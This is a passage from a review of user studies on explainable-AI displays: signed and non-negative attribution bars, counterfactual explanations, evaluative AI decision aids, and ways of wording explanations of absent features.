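| LIME | Bars for and against | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Bars for and against | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | Bars for and against | 38.7 |
| ELI5 | A table of positive and negative contributions | 36.3 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | How the output would change with each attribute | 23.9 |
| Anchors | A rule that is enough for the decision, with examples | 23.0 |

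People can therefore get useful information from signed charts, at least about a model with five attributes. But the comparison favours these charts, because two of the three questions were about the size and direction of each attribute's effect, which the charts display. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the negative bars, because no chart was tested both with and without them.

People who understood the model better trusted it slightly less. The model was biased in favour of men, and better charts made people more likely to notice the bias, so lower trust was a sensible reaction. How well people thought they understood the model correlated only loosely with how well they did understand it (r = 0.33). Asking readers whether negative bars are clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they understand the bars.

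A chart's design can also mislead. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of LIME and SHAP, notes that a LIME chart can show that a value lowers the probability of the predicted class without showing which other class gains. That class is obvious when the only options are setter and spaniel, but not when there are 200 species of bird. Some people using SHAP had trouble with its changing scale, which can make bars long even when every attribute has little effect.

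### Do negative bars help people predict a model?

In a prediction test, participants see an input and try to guess the model's answer. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared signed bars with bars whose negative values had been set to zero by a ReLU. A third group never saw bars. The 335 participants predicted which of two labels a model would choose for a person's income, a type of forest or the quality of a wine, based on five attributes. Everyone completed ten training trials with feedback in each of two sessions. People who had trained with bars then took the test both with and without them.

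| Model's task | Signed bars, shown in test | Non-negative bars, shown in test | Signed bars, training only | Non-negative bars, training only | Never any bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 86% | 80% | 80% | 74% | 68% |
| Forest type | 95% | 62% | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| Wine quality | 84% | 65% | 67% | 69% | 61% |

While the bars were visible, people shown signed bars predicted the model's output much better on the forest and wine data. Their smaller lead on the income data wasn't statistically significant.

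But signed bars almost reveal the answer. Suppose a wine's alcohol level adds 3 points towards type 2, its sulphates add 1 point towards type 2 and its acidity adds 2 points towards type 1. A reader can subtract 2 from 4 and answer "type 2" without knowing anything about wine or the model. The other version shows 3 for alcohol, 1 for sulphates and nothing for acidity, but not which type the bars support, so the reader has to remember whether similar wines were type 1 or type 2.

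In an earlier study with 20 students who thought aloud, everyone shown signed bars added them up in this way. Students shown non-negative bars used several strategies. Some looked for patterns in the importance scores alone, which doesn't work well because an attribute's importance depends on its value. In the larger study, between 22% and 35% of sessions with non-negative bars best matched a strategy of ignoring the bars. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that heatmaps like Grad-CAM's may also be harder to interpret because they discard negative values.

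Without the bars, people who had trained with signed bars did slightly better than the non-negative group on income and slightly worse on forests and wine, but none of these differences was statistically significant. These results therefore don't show that signed bars taught people more about the model. On forests, the signed group's accuracy fell from 95% with bars to 57% without them, about the same as that of people who had never seen an explanation.

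The experiment also wasn't designed to compare the displays directly. Only about one participant in seven, or roughly 16 people per task, was in the group without bars. The results describe only people who could read the charts, because the researchers excluded another 165 who failed a comprehension test.

This kind of test can't easily isolate the value of negative evidence. The non-negative version removed both the evidence against the answer and the information about which label each bar supported. Adding the label information back would make the test trivial, because every remaining bar would point to the model's answer. A better test would take the bars away and ask people to predict what the model does after an attribute changes.

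### Counterfactuals that add and counterfactuals that remove

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested explanations that describe a change. While training, 127 participants learned to predict the output of an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Others read causal explanations, for example that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and others read only a description of the result. Everyone then predicted the app's output for new cases without any explanation.

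People who read counterfactual explanations, which describe how an answer could have been different, predicted the app's answers better than people who read only descriptions, but no better than people who read causal explanations. They still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. Counterfactuals may therefore feel better than causal explanations without teaching people more.

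Participants also understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more easily than ones about quantities, such as body weight. This may help people understand explanations of absences, since "present" and "absent" are also categories.

Psychologists distinguish counterfactuals that add something from those that remove something. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an additive counterfactual as one that introduces an event that could have happened but didn't. A pertinent negative has this form, as in "if there had been a spaniel's snout, the model would have answered differently". *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that methods like SHAP, which remove inputs to measure their effect, use subtractive counterfactuals. An example is "without the setter's snout, the score would have been lower".

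The distinction matters for absences because only an additive counterfactual introduces something the input lacks. But Warren and colleagues didn't compare the two forms. Most of their counterfactuals replaced one value with another, and an empty stomach could count as either the absence of food or a category of its own, so we can't tell from their results whether people find it harder to imagine adding something to an input than removing something from it.

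Their review of earlier research does suggest that counterfactuals of any form take effort. In one eye-tracking study, people who heard a causal statement looked at one picture, while those who heard a counterfactual looked at several. In another, people were slower and less accurate at judging whether a change to the input would change a system's recommendation than at predicting the recommendation.

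### Do people make better decisions?

People often use a model to help them make their own decisions. If the model is wrong, someone who can predict its answer perfectly will still make a bad decision by following it.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that decision aids should let the user choose a hypothesis and then supply evidence for and against it, instead of recommending an answer by default. Miller calls this evaluative AI. For example, a doctor could ask what evidence supports and contradicts a diagnosis of flu, then ask the same about pneumonia.

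In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They all saw six facts about each house and weights of evidence from a model. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer. The third group saw evidence for and against all three prices, also without the answer.

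| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only for the hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The group with evidence for all three prices made slightly better decisions than the other two groups, and took no longer. The difference was statistically significant, as measured by the Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes most. In a separate study, 95 people explained their choices. Those who saw evidence for all three prices referred to it more often than the others did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support.

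The result depends partly on how often the model is wrong, and Le and colleagues chose the houses so that it was wrong half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, those who saw evidence for all three prices would reject a correct answer in about 6 more cases out of 100 than those who saw the model's answer, and would follow a wrong one in about 2 fewer. The ordinary recommendation would then probably lead to better decisions.

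Evidence for and against can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw this evidence chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

All three groups saw negative evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helps. The improvement came from showing evidence about more options. The experiment also had no group that worked without the model's help.

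*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) did include such a group. 375 people in Germany used 20 personal characteristics to estimate the probability that someone earned more than the median income. Each participant judged four people and earned more money for better estimates. People in a pretest didn't understand bar charts of the evidence well, so the final version also described the evidence in words.

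The Brier score here is the average of (estimated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 otherwise. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Help from the model | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
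| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Evidence for and against took more time but didn't measurably improve decisions, since the differences in Brier score weren't statistically significant. Participants who had to request the evidence had the worst average score, the opposite of what Kornowicz had predicted. Only 63% of them looked at the evidence on both sides for all four people.

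One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the model, which scored 0.178 on its own, was only slightly better than people without help. The evidence may also have replaced people's thinking instead of adding to it. When describing how they had decided, people without help mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, while those with evidence mentioned fewer than two.

The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. Le and colleagues compared ways of presenting a model's evidence, while Kornowicz also compared showing that evidence with giving no help. Neither gave one group all the evidence and another group only the supporting evidence, which would most directly test whether negative evidence improves decisions.

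Kornowicz's participants probably saw evidence from absences, though no one pointed it out. The characteristics included having a university degree and working part-time, and SHAP can give a score to a "no" as well as a "yes". For example, not working part-time could be evidence for a high income. The analysis didn't separate such cases from the rest, so we can't tell from it whether people used this evidence properly.

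*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows positive and negative evidence from visual concepts in images for different skin cancer diagnoses. This is closer to the setter and spaniel example than a table about income is, but according to Kornowicz, nobody had yet tested the tool empirically.

### How to word an absence

An explanation of the setter photograph could add the sentence "No spaniel's snout was found, and one would have counted against 'Irish setter'." The reader would have to understand a negation and then imagine a different picture, which both take effort. None of the user studies above tested a sentence like this, so advice about wording has to come from the psychology and from mistakes people made with other displays.

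Naming the alternative first should help, because people understand a denial more easily when they have a reason to expect the opposite. "The model considered a Sussex spaniel, but the snout doesn't match" gives them that reason. Readers can also infer from it that the snout was in view. If the dog's head is out of the frame, the explanation should say "the head isn't visible". A network that only computes s − p can't distinguish a snout that doesn't match from one that isn't visible, so someone would have to add a separate check before using either sentence.

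A table of evidence should list each value and its effect on the answer in separate columns. An entry for one of the invoices could have "no" under "Vendor registered" and "raises the risk" beside it. If the entry had only a minus sign, a reader might not know whether the vendor is unregistered or the fact lowers the risk. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues observed a similar mistake. If a detector's reliability is known, a short note such as "usually detects 9 out of 10 spaniels" would help readers judge how much it means when the detector finds nothing.

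The expert review of invoices is the closest to a test of explanations that mention absences. The experts accepted nearly all of the missing features that the contrastive method listed, but they judged only whether the explanations were suitable, so the review doesn't show whether listing missing features helps people predict the model's output. CRAFT's experiments with huskies and wolves didn't test this either.

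A direct test would give two groups the same positive evidence for "Irish setter" and tell only one of them that a spaniel's snout is absent. Both groups would then predict what happens to the score when a researcher adds the snout to the photograph. A third group should read that something irrelevant is absent, such as a fire engine, because an extra sentence might make people more careful whatever it says.
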